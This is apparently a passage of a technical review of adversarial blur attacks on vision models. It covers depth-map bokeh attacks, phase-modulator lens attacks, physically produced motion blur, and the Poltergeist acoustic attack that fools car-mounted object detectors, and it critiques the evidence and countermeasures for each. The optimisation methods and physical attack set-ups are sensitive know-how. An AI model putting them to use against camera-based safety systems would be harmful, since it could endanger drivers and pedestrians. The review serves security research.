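The learned filters transfer well. At 20 decibels, a filter made for one network achieved 69% to 102% of the success of the filter made for the network under attack. The same ratio for ABBA, with Inception-v3 as the source, is 41% to 46%. The filter's small size may be part of the reason, since a handful of parameters can't closely fit one network's peculiarities, but it can't be the whole reason, because ABBA-pixel has over a million parameters and reaches 72% to 83%.

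*Almost for Free* also claims that blur filters cannot match learned filters at the same signal-to-noise ratio. That may well be true, but the ratio is the $L_2$ norm on another scale, so it measures blur no better than the norm does.

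## How can focus errors be optimised to fool a classifier?

ABBA optimises a motion path and the time spent along it. An attacker using defocus has less to choose, because the kernel is always roughly a disc, and in a real photograph the lens settings and the scene determine its size at each pixel. Huang and colleagues' AdvBokeh attack avoids this restriction by altering the depth map in rendering software.

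### How distance sets the size of the disc

The usual calculation treats the lens as infinitely thin. A scene point at distance $D$ then spreads into a disc of diameter

$$c = A\,\frac{f}{D}\,\frac{|D-P|}{P-f}, \qquad A = \frac{f}{N}.$$

Here $f$ is the focal length, $P$ is the distance the lens is focused on, and $A$ is the diameter of the aperture, the opening that lets in light. Photographers describe the aperture by its f-number, $N$. Huang and colleagues give the same formula for the radius, which is half as large.

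A 50 mm lens at f/1.8 has an aperture 27.8 mm wide. When focused at 2 m, it spreads a point at 4 m into a disc 27.8 × (50/4000) × (2000/1950), or about 0.36 mm, across. If the picture comes from a sensor 36 mm wide and is scaled down to 299 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.12 mm of the sensor, so the disc is about 3 pixels wide. At f/16 the disc is a third of a pixel wide, and the point looks sharp.

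As the point moves farther away, the disc grows toward a limit of 0.71 mm, or about 6 pixels. The fixed defocus baseline in the ABBA study had a kernel size of 15, so its blur was much heavier than any background blur from this lens at this focus.

### AdvBokeh: changing the depth map

AdvBokeh relies on CoCNet (circle-of-confusion predictive network), which takes a sharp photograph and a depth map scaled from 0 to 1 and returns the photograph with a blurred background. Huang and colleagues trained it on 4,694 pairs of photographs, each showing one scene at f/16 and f/1.8. They derived its structure from the physics of the lens, but it renders blur in three steps without evaluating the formula for the circle of confusion.

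1. It shrinks the photograph to several smaller sizes.
2. For every pixel at each size, it predicts an 11 by 11 kernel and applies it. On a smaller copy the same kernel covers more of the scene, so it can imitate a larger disc.
3. It enlarges the results and adds a weighted sum of them to the original photograph.

The output is

$$\hat{I} = I + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j \odot T_j,$$

where $I$ is the sharp photograph, $T_j$ is one of the five enlarged results, $w_j$ is its map of weights, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

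The attacker freezes CoCNet and searches for a change $\delta$ to the depth map $d$ that raises the loss of the classifier $g$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(g(R(I,\, d+\delta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where $R$ is CoCNet. Huang and colleagues used 50 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that moves along the gradient and then pulls any change beyond the limit back to it. The photograph stays as it was. On a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the attacker has 89,401 depth values to adjust.

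The attack has three versions, each with a different limit on how far the depth may change at any pixel. The plain version changes each depth value independently, by at most 0.0003. The smoothed version, with a limit of 0.008, averages each pixel's change with those of its neighbours so that the altered depth map doesn't look noisy. The background-only version, with a limit of 0.0006, doesn't change depth in the region in focus, because viewers look there first.

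Huang and colleagues tested all three on 1,000 pictures from the NeurIPS 2017 competition, which was also the source of ABBA's test images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four classifiers.

| Images | ResNet-50 | VGG | DenseNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 92.3 | 89.0 | 94.6 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary rendered blur | 86.4 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 79.7 |
| Plain attack | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
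| Smoothed attack | 5.4 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Background-only attack | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The second row is a control, because the same network rendered those pictures from unaltered depth maps. Ordinary blur lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 6 points, and the plain attack lowers it by another 82. The experiment did not test random changes to the depth map within the same limit, so it is unknown how much of the 82-point drop is due to the optimisation.

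The three versions do similar damage, but their limits are so different that the similarity is weak evidence of which is stronger. Comparing the limits is more informative, since the smoothed attack did about as much damage as the plain one with a limit 27 times as large. Averaging cancels part of each change, so the real difference in depth may be less than 27-fold. Still, the plain attack seems to depend on depth values that vary sharply from one pixel to the next.

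### Transferability

AdvBokeh's images do much less harm to networks that the attacker didn't target. When the plain attack targeted ResNet-50, VGG's accuracy on the images was 69.5%, DenseNet's was 77.1% and MobileNetV2's was 67.5%. Across all twelve pairings of a targeted network with an untargeted one, the untargeted network's accuracy stayed between 66% and 80%.

Part of that loss comes from ordinary blur. Compared with the ordinary rendered pictures, the plain attack takes off a further 8 to 15 points on a network it wasn't made for and 76 to 84 on its own target. The background-only version transfers slightly better, at 8 to 18 points, and the smoothed version transfers worse, at 5 to 11.

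Huang and colleagues also compared example images from their attack with images from two attacks that recolour photographs, and judged their own far more natural. This is plausible, because blurred backgrounds are more common in photographs than unnatural colours, such as a purple tree. But they relied on their own judgement of a few examples and did not use a panel of viewers.

### A test on deblurring

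Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacked pictures also have a constructive use. They fine-tuned IFAN, a network that removes defocus blur, on its original training pictures plus AdvBokeh versions of them.

| Measure | IFAN | Fine-tuned IFAN |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 25.366 | 25.381 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.78885 | 0.78887 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.21739 | 0.21836 |

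PSNR is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. SSIM compares the local structure of two images, and LPIPS compares the internal features that a trained network computes from them. PSNR rose from 25.37 to 25.38, which means the mean squared error fell by about 0.3%, and LPIPS got slightly worse.

Differences this small could come from the additional training alone, so they only weakly support Huang and colleagues' view that the attacked pictures help. The comparison doesn't include a copy of IFAN fine-tuned for just as long on the original pictures or on ordinary rendered blur.

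### Does the attack exploit optics or the renderer?

Huang and colleagues alter depth because it is a physical quantity, and they present AdvBokeh as a way to study how classifiers respond to real-world depth variation. It is doubtful that the plain attack does this, given the size of its depth changes.

With a lens, a depth change of 0.0003 could hardly cause a drop from 86.4% to 4.6%. If the depth scale runs evenly from the camera to a distance of 10 m, that change moves a scene point by 3 mm. For the 50 mm lens above, moving a point from 4 m to 4.003 m widens its disc by 0.002 pixels. This shifts about 0.15% of the point's light outwards, which could change a pixel by at most 0.4 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255, and rounding would erase most of that. Even on a depth scale that runs to 100 m, the disc would grow by only about 0.02 pixels.

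CoCNet is a neural network, and the attacker optimises one of its inputs, much as a noise attack optimises the input of a classifier. CoCNet adds a sum to the photograph, and nothing in its output formula forces that sum to produce a blur. A well-chosen disturbance might therefore make it add a faint pattern that misleads the classifier.

CoCNet also makes little use of depth when it renders normally. Compared with real f/1.8 photographs, the version with a depth map had a PSNR of 24.81, and the version without one had 24.78. The network evidently derives most of the blur from the input photograph, so the influence of tiny depth changes under attack is unlikely to come from anything it learned about distance in training.

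In the background-only version, changing the background's depth can also alter how CoCNet renders the subject, because the network processes the whole picture in shared layers and normalises its features across the image. A real lens would not do this, since changing the distance of a background point alters only where that point's light falls.

The similarity scores published in the AdvBokeh paper are ambiguous. According to the text, they compare attacked pictures with ordinary rendered ones, but according to the table's caption, they compare them with the sharp originals. All twelve PSNR values lie between 26.4 and 26.6, a narrow range that fits the caption better. If the text is right, the attack typically changed pixels by about 12 brightness levels, far more than the lens formula permits for such small changes in depth. If the caption is right, ordinary background blur accounts for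 much of the difference, and little can be learned about the attack from the scores.

The claim that the plain attack exploits the learned renderer is therefore an inference rather than a measured result. The case is weaker for the smoothed attack, because its limit would allow a shift of up to 8 cm on the 10 m scale. However, even this shift widens the disc at 4 m by only 0.06 pixels.

One test is to render the altered depth maps with a physical lens model and classify the results. If ResNet-50's accuracy returned to about 86%, the attack would depend on CoCNet. *Dr.Bokeh* (2023) describes a suitable renderer that follows the geometry of the lens and accounts for near objects hiding far ones. The renderer is also differentiable, and its developers used it to optimise depth maps from blurred photographs, so an experimenter could run the whole attack through it to measure how large a depth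 change the attack needs.

An easier check is to save the altered depth map as an 8-bit image. The levels in such an image are 0.0039 apart, 13 times the most the plain attack can change a depth value, so rounding should remove nearly all of the change.

If the inference is right, AdvBokeh still matters for phones that render background blur in software, but an attacker would have to alter the depth map after the phone estimates it and before the phone renders the picture. An attacker with that access could probably alter the picture directly.

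### Attacks through focus distance and aperture

A physical attack would control the settings of the camera. There appears to be no published attack that optimises focus distance or aperture against a classifier, but the lens formula shows how little freedom it would have. Rearranged, the formula becomes

$$c = K\left|1 - \frac{P}{D}\right|, \qquad K = \frac{Af}{P-f}.$$

The expression inside the bars is linear in $1/D$. The focus distance and the aperture determine that line, and therefore the size of the blur disc at every distance in the scene. The table shows how focus alone changes the disc's diameter, in pixels, for the same lens at f/1.8, with a subject at 2 m and a wall at 4 m.

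| Focus distance | Subject at 2 m | Wall at 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 m | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 m | 2.9 | 0 |
| Infinity | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Changing the focus distance alone cannot give the subject a blur disc of 6 pixels while keeping the wall sharp. The attacker could do this by focusing on the wall and opening the aperture to about f/0.9, if the lens allowed it, but those settings would also determine the blur at every other distance in the scene.

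An attacker can also optimise focus errors with gradient steps. *Fine-grained Defocus Blur Control for Generative Image Models* (2025) uses the lens formula with a soft-edged disc, which gives a usable gradient much as fractional shifts do in ABBA. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a differentiable camera simulator, adds a gain that users calibrate, which would help an attacker match a particular camera.

An attacker who controls only focus distance and aperture hardly needs gradients. A hundred focus distances and seven apertures make 700 pictures of a scene, and the attacker can try them all and keep the one that harms the classifier's prediction most. This search is also a more reliable test than ABBA's, because it can't get stuck at a mediocre blur. The average result over the 700 pictures would serve as the random control that most of these studies lack.

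*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses scene depth to render pictures focused on the near or far part of a scene. It picks the focus region at random instead of optimising it to fool a classifier, so it measures ordinary robustness.

Many cameras have no focus setting, so a focus attack on them would have to alter the lens itself. Their blur also stops depending on depth beyond a certain distance, which *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) puts at several metres for car lenses.

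Other attacks involve lenses but have different goals. *Adversarial Zoom Lens* (2022) fools classifiers by zooming. The researchers used a phone camera because they couldn't fit a zoom lens inside a self-driving car's camera. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) covers part of a camera's view with an extra lens and optimises the set-up to make a network misjudge distances. The extra lens has its own focus, which blurs part of the picture. The attackers try to reduce this blur because it makes the false distance less accurate.

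In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), the attacker optimises the pattern in front of a fixed lens. The patterns fooled the classifier behind one lens 90% of the time but transferred to another lens less than 10% of the time, apparently because each lens passes fine detail differently.

### Shaping the light inside the lens

Defocus is one of many ways a lens can fail to bring light to a point. Each part of the aperture delays the light slightly, and the pattern of delays determines the blur kernel. In *Light Lies*, Kim, Kim and Song (2021) optimised this pattern to fool a classifier. They placed a spatial light modulator between the camera lens and the sensor. This small panel can delay light by a different amount at each pixel.

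If $\phi(u)$ is the delay at position $u$ in the aperture, expressed as a phase angle, the kernel is

$$k = |\mathcal{F}(H)|^2, \qquad H(u) = \begin{cases} e^{i\phi(u)} & \text{inside the aperture} \\ 0 & \text{outside,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. Squaring makes every weight non-negative, so whatever delays the attacker picks, the result is a genuine blur. Ordinary defocus corresponds to a bowl-shaped pattern of delays whose depth is a single number. The modulator has 224 by 224 pixels and so offers up to 50,176 numbers.

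The optimiser raises the classification loss while keeping the blurred picture close to the unattacked one. It begins with a heavy penalty on visible change, relaxes the penalty when it fails, and stops as soon as the classifier errs. Kim and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pictures from the NeurIPS 2017 competition, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Network | No attack | Optimised delays | Random delays |
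|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.6 | 33.4 | 89.4 |
| VGG16 | 84.0 | 26.0 | 82.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 86.0 | 32.3 | 86.0 |

The random delays changed the pictures about as much as the optimised ones, measured by PSNR, but lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. This control, which AdvBokeh lacks, shows that the optimisation causes nearly all the loss of accuracy here. However, the attack transferred poorly between networks. Pictures made for one network lowered another's accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, which is unsurprising because the attack stops at the smallest change that works.

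Kim and colleagues then built the system and pointed it at ten real objects, including a syringe and a ping-pong ball, from about a metre away. ResNet-50 and VGG16 recognised all ten without the attack and none with it. For comparison, the team used the modulator to produce ordinary defocus, astigmatism and spherical aberration at strengths that gave similar SSIM scores. ResNet-50 still recognised all ten objects under each aberration, and VGG16 recognised nine.

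Ten objects is a small sample, and the attacked and defocused pictures weren't perfectly matched. For ResNet-50, the attacked pictures had a PSNR of 33.4, against 36.0 for the defocused ones, so their mean squared error was nearly twice as large. Still, that difference doesn't easily explain a gap between none and ten. Mild defocus appears to be nearly harmless to these classifiers, but a kernel of similar visual severity can fool them if its shape is unconstrained. An attacker who can only turn the focus ring should expect much less success than Kim and colleagues had.

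Few cameras contain a light modulator, but Kim and colleagues point out that some microscopes, holographic systems and optical encryption devices do, and that an attacker could take over the computer that controls it. A follow-up, *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* (2025), describes an attack that needs no gradients. It changes the delay in simple shapes and measures how the classifier's scores respond. Its average success rate ranged from 32% to 63%, depending on the size, number and strength of the shapes. *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?* (Boloor, Wu and colleagues, 2021) simulated a tampered lens that causes errors only when a particular patch is in the scene, so routine testing of the camera would not reveal it.

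### Fixed kernels from lens aberrations

Real lenses have aberrations even without an attack. OpticsBench, the 2023 test set from Müller and colleagues, covers astigmatism, coma (which gives a point a comet-like tail), trefoil (a three-lobed shape), and a category for defocus and spherical aberration. It uses Zernike polynomials, a standard family of patterns with one coefficient for each aberration, to describe how light is delayed across the aperture. Eight patterns at five strengths give 40 kernels.

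The kernels in OpticsBench are fixed. Müller and colleagues tuned the coefficients without using a classifier, so that each kernel is about as blurry as the matching disc in ImageNet-C. They contrast this with attacks that optimise for a particular model. OpticsBench therefore measures corruption robustness. Choosing the most harmful of the 40 kernels for each picture would turn it into a small adversarial test, with the average over the kernels as the control.

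In their extended study *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) found that average accuracy fell from 76.6% on ImageNet to 42.7% on OpticsBench. They also ranked the networks by accuracy on disc blur at the second-highest strength and compared this ranking with those for the aberrations. When they excluded networks with special robustness training, the rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.29 to 0.36 for three of the aberrations and 0.06 for coma, which is indistinguishable from no relation. A classifier that does well on disc blur may therefore do badly on coma of the same size, so a defence tested only on disc blur may still be vulnerable to an attacker who can alter a lens.

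An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also did poorly on the aberrations, which agrees with the failure of noise-trained networks against ABBA.

The extended study adds LensCorruptions, a set of kernels computed by tracing rays through 100 real lens designs, selected from 718 to span the range of quality. These kernels are also fixed, and they vary with distance from the centre of the lens but not with scene depth, so they can't represent a background that is blurrier than its subject. Müller and colleagues consider the stronger OpticsBench kernels larger than the blur that real lenses would normally cause across a whole picture, but make an exception for small objects such as distant pedestrians, which may be only tens of pixels high.

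## Can a real camera produce the blur that the optimiser finds?

ABBA blurs an existing photograph, so its optimiser can choose movements that no real camera could follow. An attacker who has to create the blur while taking the picture has fewer options. Guo and colleagues name three obstacles: the attacker can't set the kernel weights of a real exposure directly, needs a robot arm to move the camera precisely, and has to convert shifts in pixels into movements in centimetres.

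The physical version of the attack avoids the first obstacle by fixing every weight at $1/N$, as developers of deblurring software do when they make training pictures. It also gives the object and the background the same shift, so a single camera movement can blur both. The optimiser then chooses only the horizontal and vertical parts of that shift.

Real movement is often uneven, so physically realistic blur doesn't require equal weights. Imposing them in the NormalBlur control removed nearly half of ABBA's success on Inception-v3. The shared shift reduces success only slightly by comparison.

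### From pixels to centimetres

When a camera slides sideways by a distance $t$, a point at depth $Z$ moves across the picture in the opposite direction by $s$ pixels, where

$$s = \frac{F\,t}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{s\,Z}{F}.$$

Here $F$ is the focal length in pixels, which calibration software can estimate from test pictures. Guo and colleagues propose getting $Z$ from a camera that records depth as well as colour.

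A camera with a 70-degree field of view that produces pictures 299 pixels wide has an $F$ of about 214 pixels. It has to slide 3.5 cm to shift the image of a cup half a metre away by 15 pixels, and 42 cm to do the same for a car 6 m away. The limit ABBA used on the competition photographs was 40% of the picture's width. To shift the car that far, the camera would have to slide 3.4 m within one exposure, which means travelling at about 120 km/h if the exposure lasted a tenth of a second.

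The formula also implies that sliding the camera 3.5 cm moves the cup 15 pixels but a wall 3 m away only 2.5. A sliding camera can therefore give object and background the same shift only if they are equally far away. Turning the camera by about 4 degrees would move both by roughly 15 pixels, at least near the centre of the picture, so the shared shift suits a turning camera better than the sliding one that Guo and colleagues assume when they convert it.

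### Seventy cars in a simulator

They tested the physical version in AirSim, a simulator in which a program can place a camera precisely and read the depth of every pixel. The scene was a residential neighbourhood with 70 cars of different styles. For each car, they chose a viewpoint from which a network such as Inception-v3 recognised it, took a sharp picture, and computed the adversarial shift and the matching camera movement. They then moved the camera in a straight line to the end point, taking $N$ pictures along the way, and averaged them.

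The table gives success rates in per cent. The first row is for the blurred image the attack computed, and the second is for the average of the pictures from the moving camera.

| Image | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | 97.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| Moving camera | 85.3 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 11.0 |

The number of pictures behind these rates is unclear. Seven of the eight rates cannot come from a whole number out of 70 cars, but all eight are close to a whole number out of 82, so some cars may appear in more than one view.

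The 12-point drop on Inception-v3 reflects only what changes when a camera moves through a three-dimensional scene, such as near objects shifting more than far ones. It does not measure the full effect of making the attack physical, because the published procedure had already given the computed images equal weights and a shared shift.

The 97.6% is surprisingly high, because equal weights reached only 36% on the competition photographs, even with separate shifts for object and background. Rendered cars may be easier to misclassify than photographs, or the simulator runs may have allowed longer movements. Guo and colleagues don't state a separate limit for those runs. Either way, the 85.3% is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on photographs.

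On the other three networks, the success rate fell from 83–90% to 10–15%. Guo and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible cause is the way the computed images were filled in at the edges. A program that shifts a finished picture has to fill in the strip that comes into view, whereas a moving camera records what is really there. If the shifts were long, the filled-in strips could have misled all four networks. Cropping the edges off the computed images and classifying them again would test this.

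Some of the 10–15% may not be due to the attack either, because the paper doesn't give the other networks' error rates on the sharp views. The experimenters also didn't move the camera the same distance in random directions, which would have shown how much harm any movement of that length does.

The weak transfer partly makes up for that missing control. Ordinary loss of detail should cause errors in all four networks, but the other three rarely failed on the pictures that Inception-v3 misclassified 85% of the time. Unless Inception-v3 is unusually bad at blurred, rendered cars, the optimiser found movements that exploit weaknesses specific to that network. An attacker who doesn't know which network processes the camera's images would gain little from these movements.

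The simulation tests the geometry of the attack, but not whether a real camera would record the same blur. It creates the blur by averaging separate snapshots, so the camera's speed doesn't matter, and it doesn't model how a sensor responds to a long exposure.

### A cup and a mobile phone

Guo and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack's blur with a mobile phone. They photographed a cup, ran the attack against Inception-v3 and noted the direction and distance of the shift. Then they moved the phone in that direction by hand during a longer exposure. Inception-v3 misclassified both the computed image and the new photograph. The supplement shows four more real-camera examples.

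These are demonstrations, with no measured success rate. The experimenters set the length of the movement by trial and error rather than from the cup's depth. They don't say how many photographs they took before one worked, or how often a random shake of similar length fools the network. The experiment shows that a hand-held phone can take a motion-blurred picture that Inception-v3 gets wrong, which is unsurprising, but it doesn't show that the computed direction helped.

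### How photographed blur differs from simulated blur

Even with the right movement, a photograph won't match the computed image, partly because of gamma encoding. Image files store roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2, rather than a value proportional to the light. This leaves more of the available levels for dark tones.

A sensor adds up light during the exposure, and the camera then encodes the total. ABBA's formula averages the encoded pixel values without first converting them back to light intensities. If the image at a pixel is black for half the exposure and white for the other half, the camera stores about 186 on the scale from 0 to 255, but averaging the encoded values gives 128. The error is largest at high-contrast edges, where blur changes the picture most.

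Bright lights cause a bigger error. Suppose a street lamp is 15 times as bright as the brightest level the sensor can record, and its image moves across 15 pixels during the exposure. Each pixel still receives enough light to reach the maximum, so the photograph shows a white streak, stored as 255. A sharp photograph also stores the lamp as 255, with no record of how much brighter it was. Simulated blur spreads that 255 over 15 pixels, which makes the streak much too faint: each pixel gets 74 if the program averages light and 17 if it averages stored values.

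Rim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Blur Dataset for Learning and Benchmarking Deblurring Algorithms*, note that blending sharp frames can't reproduce these streaks. To photograph real blur, they put two cameras behind a beam splitter, a piece of glass that sends the same view to both. One took a half-second exposure while the other took a short, sharp one. The resulting collection, RealBlur, has 4,556 pairs from 232 dimly lit scenes. The deblurring network SRN-DeblurNet scored 28.56 dB on it in its published form and 31.38 dB when Rim and colleagues trained it with their real blur, which cut the mean squared error by almost half. However, according to *Towards Real-World Video Deblurring by Exploring Blur Formation Process* (2022), networks trained on the existing real collections do poorly on other real pictures.

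Real camera shake also blurs some parts of a picture differently from others. In one RealBlur photograph, the streaks left by lights have different shapes in different regions. If a camera rolls by one degree around its lens axis, the centre of a 299-pixel picture stays still while the corners move almost 4 pixels. The physical version of ABBA instead gives every pixel the same straight path.

Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, recorded real and simulated blur from the same hand movements to find out which differences between the two matter. For their RSBlur dataset, they placed two sensors behind one lens. While one sensor took a blurred picture over 0.1 seconds, the other took nine sharp pictures of 0.005 seconds each. Averaging the nine simulates the real blur, but they cover less than half of the exposure, which leaves gaps in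 the motion path.

The experimenters trained SRN-DeblurNet on several versions of the simulated blur and tested each trained network on 3,360 real blurred photographs.

| Training pictures | PSNR on real blur (dB) |
|---|---|
| Stored values averaged | 30.12 |
| Light averaged | 30.90 |
| Light averaged, gaps filled | 30.20 |
| Light averaged, gaps filled, simple noise | 31.77 |
| The same, with simulated bright streaks | 31.83 |
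| The same, with realistic noise and camera processing | 32.06 |
| Real blur | 32.53 |

Averaging light instead of stored pixel values gained 0.8 dB. Filling the gaps between frames with interpolated ones made the result worse at first. Rim and colleagues attribute this to a lack of noise, because averaging 65 frames instead of nine removes most of the grain of a real photograph. Once they added noise, the interpolated frames helped slightly. The last simulated version closed about four-fifths of the distance between the crudest simulation and real blur.

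Simulated streaks gained only 0.06 dB over the whole test set, but about half of the photographs in it had no clipped highlights. On the half with clipped highlights, the gain was 0.19 dB, and it rose to 0.30 dB when the experimenters copied the clipped pixels from the real photograph.

The right simulation also depends on the camera. In a further test, a pipeline that imitated the RealBlur camera's processing did better than a simpler one on RealBlur but worse on pictures from another camera. So an attacker who wants a computed blur to still work in a real photograph would have to model the victim's camera as well as the movement.

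All these figures measure deblurring, so they can't be converted into attack success rates. A difference that affects a deblurring network may not affect a classifier, or the reverse. But the RSBlur design would suit a test of ABBA. An experimenter could use a robot arm to repeat an adversarial movement, take one long exposure and a burst of short ones, and compare the classifier's errors on the long exposure with its errors on the average of the short ones. If the errors differed, adding gamma, clipping and noise to the average one at a time would identify the cause.

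### Blurring a camera with sound

An attacker may not need to move the camera to blur its pictures. Many cameras contain motion sensors and a stabiliser, which counters shaking by shifting the lens or the image sensor, or by correcting the picture in software. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used sound to exploit this mechanism. Sound at the resonant frequency of a motion sensor's tiny moving parts can make the sensor register movement that isn't happening. The stabiliser then compensates for the false movement and blurs the picture, even though the camera is steady.

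The attack targets object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and give it a label and a confidence score. The attacker chooses false accelerations along three axes and a false rate of roll. Sideways acceleration produces a straight smear, acceleration towards or away from the scene stretches the picture from its centre, and roll smears it along arcs. These four numbers determine every pixel's path, so the attacker can't produce the speckle that ABBA-pixel produces.

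Ji and colleagues assume the attacker sees only the detector's labels and scores. They search with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next blur to try. The objective combines the detector's scores with a penalty on how much the picture changes.

In simulation, they used 200 pictures from each of two driving collections and five detectors, one of them from Baidu's Apollo driving software. There were three goals:

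- Hiding a chosen object succeeded every time.
- Creating an object that matters to a driver, such as a person or a car, succeeded 87.9% of the time.
- Altering a label, so that an object that matters became one that doesn't or the reverse, succeeded 95.1% of the time.

Making the detector report a chosen class was much harder. Depending on the detector and dataset, attacks succeeded 17% to 46% of the time at creating an object of that class, and 17% to 34% of the time at changing an existing object's label to that class.

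The perfect score for hiding objects is the least informative of these results, because enough blur of any kind will hide anything. In a preliminary test with Photoshop filters, the same researchers found that a car was no longer detected as they increased a horizontal blur. The published comparison doesn't include random blurs of the same strength, which would have shown how much the search adds. Making the detector report a bus where there is none is better evidence that the choice of blur matters.

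The real-world test used a smartphone mounted in a car, which drove through four kinds of scene while a sound source inside the car was aimed at the phone. Each of the 12 attacks produced a five-second video of 150 frames. The table gives the goal of each attack and the percentage of frames in which it fooled Faster R-CNN, one of the five detectors.

| Scene | Hide | Create | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|
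| City lane | Person, 98.1 | Truck, 17.1 | Car to bus, 81.4 |
| Crossroads | Car, 100 | Bus, 75.7 | Car to boat, 54.4 |
| Tunnel | Car, 100 | Truck, 43.9 | Traffic light to person, 15.0 |
| Campus road | Car, 95.2 | Person, 37.9 | Car to person, 21.7 |
| Average | 98.3 | 43.7 | 43.1 |

The averages for creating and altering are each based on four trials, with results that range from 15% to 81%. The 1,800 frames are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because frames from one short video resemble each other.

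The averages aren't directly comparable with the much higher simulated rates of 87.9% and 95.1%, which count any of several labels as a success, because each real attack had to produce one particular label. When simulated attacks on Faster R-CNN also had to produce a particular label, their success rates were 38% to 41% for creating and 21% to 31% for altering. The real attacks did at least as well. Four goals of each kind are too few to show that real attacks are easier, but the results give no sign that the blur lost its effect when a camera produced it.

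This is stronger evidence than the phone trial with the cup, because the photographs came from a real sensor and the tests gave a success rate. But the car was moving, and Ji and colleagues don't report how often the detector missed the same objects or invented others without the sound, so the effect of the sound can't be separated from that of the road. They found that background noise and conversation hardly disturb the motion sensors, so ordinary sounds are unlikely to set off the effect.

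The blur from a stabiliser is also more limited than ABBA's. According to *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, which models the same mechanism in an attack on video trackers, optical stabilisers can usually shift the picture by at most 1% to 3% of its width. On a picture 299 pixels wide, that is 3 to 9 pixels, compared with about 120 under ABBA's limit. The same paper models the stabiliser as vibrating, which leaves a doubled edge, whereas Ji and colleagues' formula spaces the positions evenly, as in a steady movement. An attack optimised for one blur might not work with the other.

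Ji and colleagues say they have not attacked the built-in camera of a self-driving car, and that it isn't clear which current products are at risk. Their model also assumes that the stabiliser exactly reverses any movement the sensor reports.

### Later tests and countermeasures

*Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, an extended version by the same group, adds two systems that detect road lanes. In *Giving AI a Headache*, an independent study from June 2026, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues found a much smaller effect with a different set-up. They used audible sound to shake a webcam that has no stabiliser while it filmed 100 pictures on a monitor. At the worst frequencies, YOLOv11's detection rate fell by nearly 10%. They suspect that the sound moved the webcam's lightweight autofocus lens.

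This experiment's main contribution is evidence that a camera can be vulnerable without a stabiliser. It doesn't replicate *Poltergeist*, because the experimenters swept through frequencies without optimising the blur against the detector, and they counted detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, which doesn't show whether the labels were right. They also fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so the experiment doesn't test sound that has travelled through air, although they present audible sound as a threat at longer range.

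Sound still works against some stabilised cameras. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) uses it to disturb the motorised mount of a commercial drone's camera, although the attack misleads the tracker by making the view drift rather than by blurring it.

Ji and colleagues suggest several countermeasures but don't test them. Sound-absorbing material around the motion sensor, or a filter that removes signals outside its normal range, would address the cause of the blur. A microphone could detect the attack and warn the system. A second stabiliser that uses only the pixels could reduce the remaining blur, and a car could compare the camera's detections with those of its radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They also list adversarial training, which would somewhat reduce the detector's ability to generalise.

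Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues claim that adversarial training and input processing can't help, because the attack distorts the picture as the camera captures it and doesn't alter its pixels directly. This argument is weak because the detector receives only pixels, whatever caused the blur, and the paper reports no test of either defence. Shielding the sensor doesn't require predicting which blur an attacker will choose, but it doesn't protect against someone who can shake the camera itself.

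## What does adversarial blur do to trackers and detectors that work on video?

Trackers follow objects through a video. A single-object tracker is given a box around one object in the first frame and has to find that object in every later frame. A multi-object tracker has to find all the people or cars in view and keep track of which is which.

ABBA has to make up a movement because it works from a single photograph, but in video two neighbouring frames show how the scene moved, so the attacker can blur along the true path. The attacker also has much less time. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, which leaves time for only a few gradient steps. However, the attack may not need to blur every frame. Many trackers search for the object near where they last found it, so one wrong estimate can send the next search to the wrong part of the picture.

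### Blurring along the real motion

*Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) extended ABBA's idea to single-object trackers. Its attack, ABA, digitally alters each frame before the tracker receives it.

1. A network estimates the optical flow, which is the distance and direction that each pixel moved between the previous frame and the current one.
2. The attack splits this movement into 16 steps and creates 17 pictures along the way. It makes each picture by shifting the previous frame forwards and the current frame backwards, then averaging the two.
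3. A weighted sum of the 17 pictures gives the blurred frame.

In symbols,

$$\hat{I}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{17} A^i \odot I^i_t, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{17} A^i = 1, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{16} W^i = 1,$$

where the sums hold at every pixel. The motion ratio $W^i$ is the share of the movement that takes place in step $i$, and so determines where the pictures $I^i_t$ lie along the path. The accumulation weight $A^i$ is the share of the exposure that picture $i$ contributes. If a pixel moves 16 places, equal ratios move it one place per step. A first ratio of one half would move it eight places at once and leave a gap in the streak.

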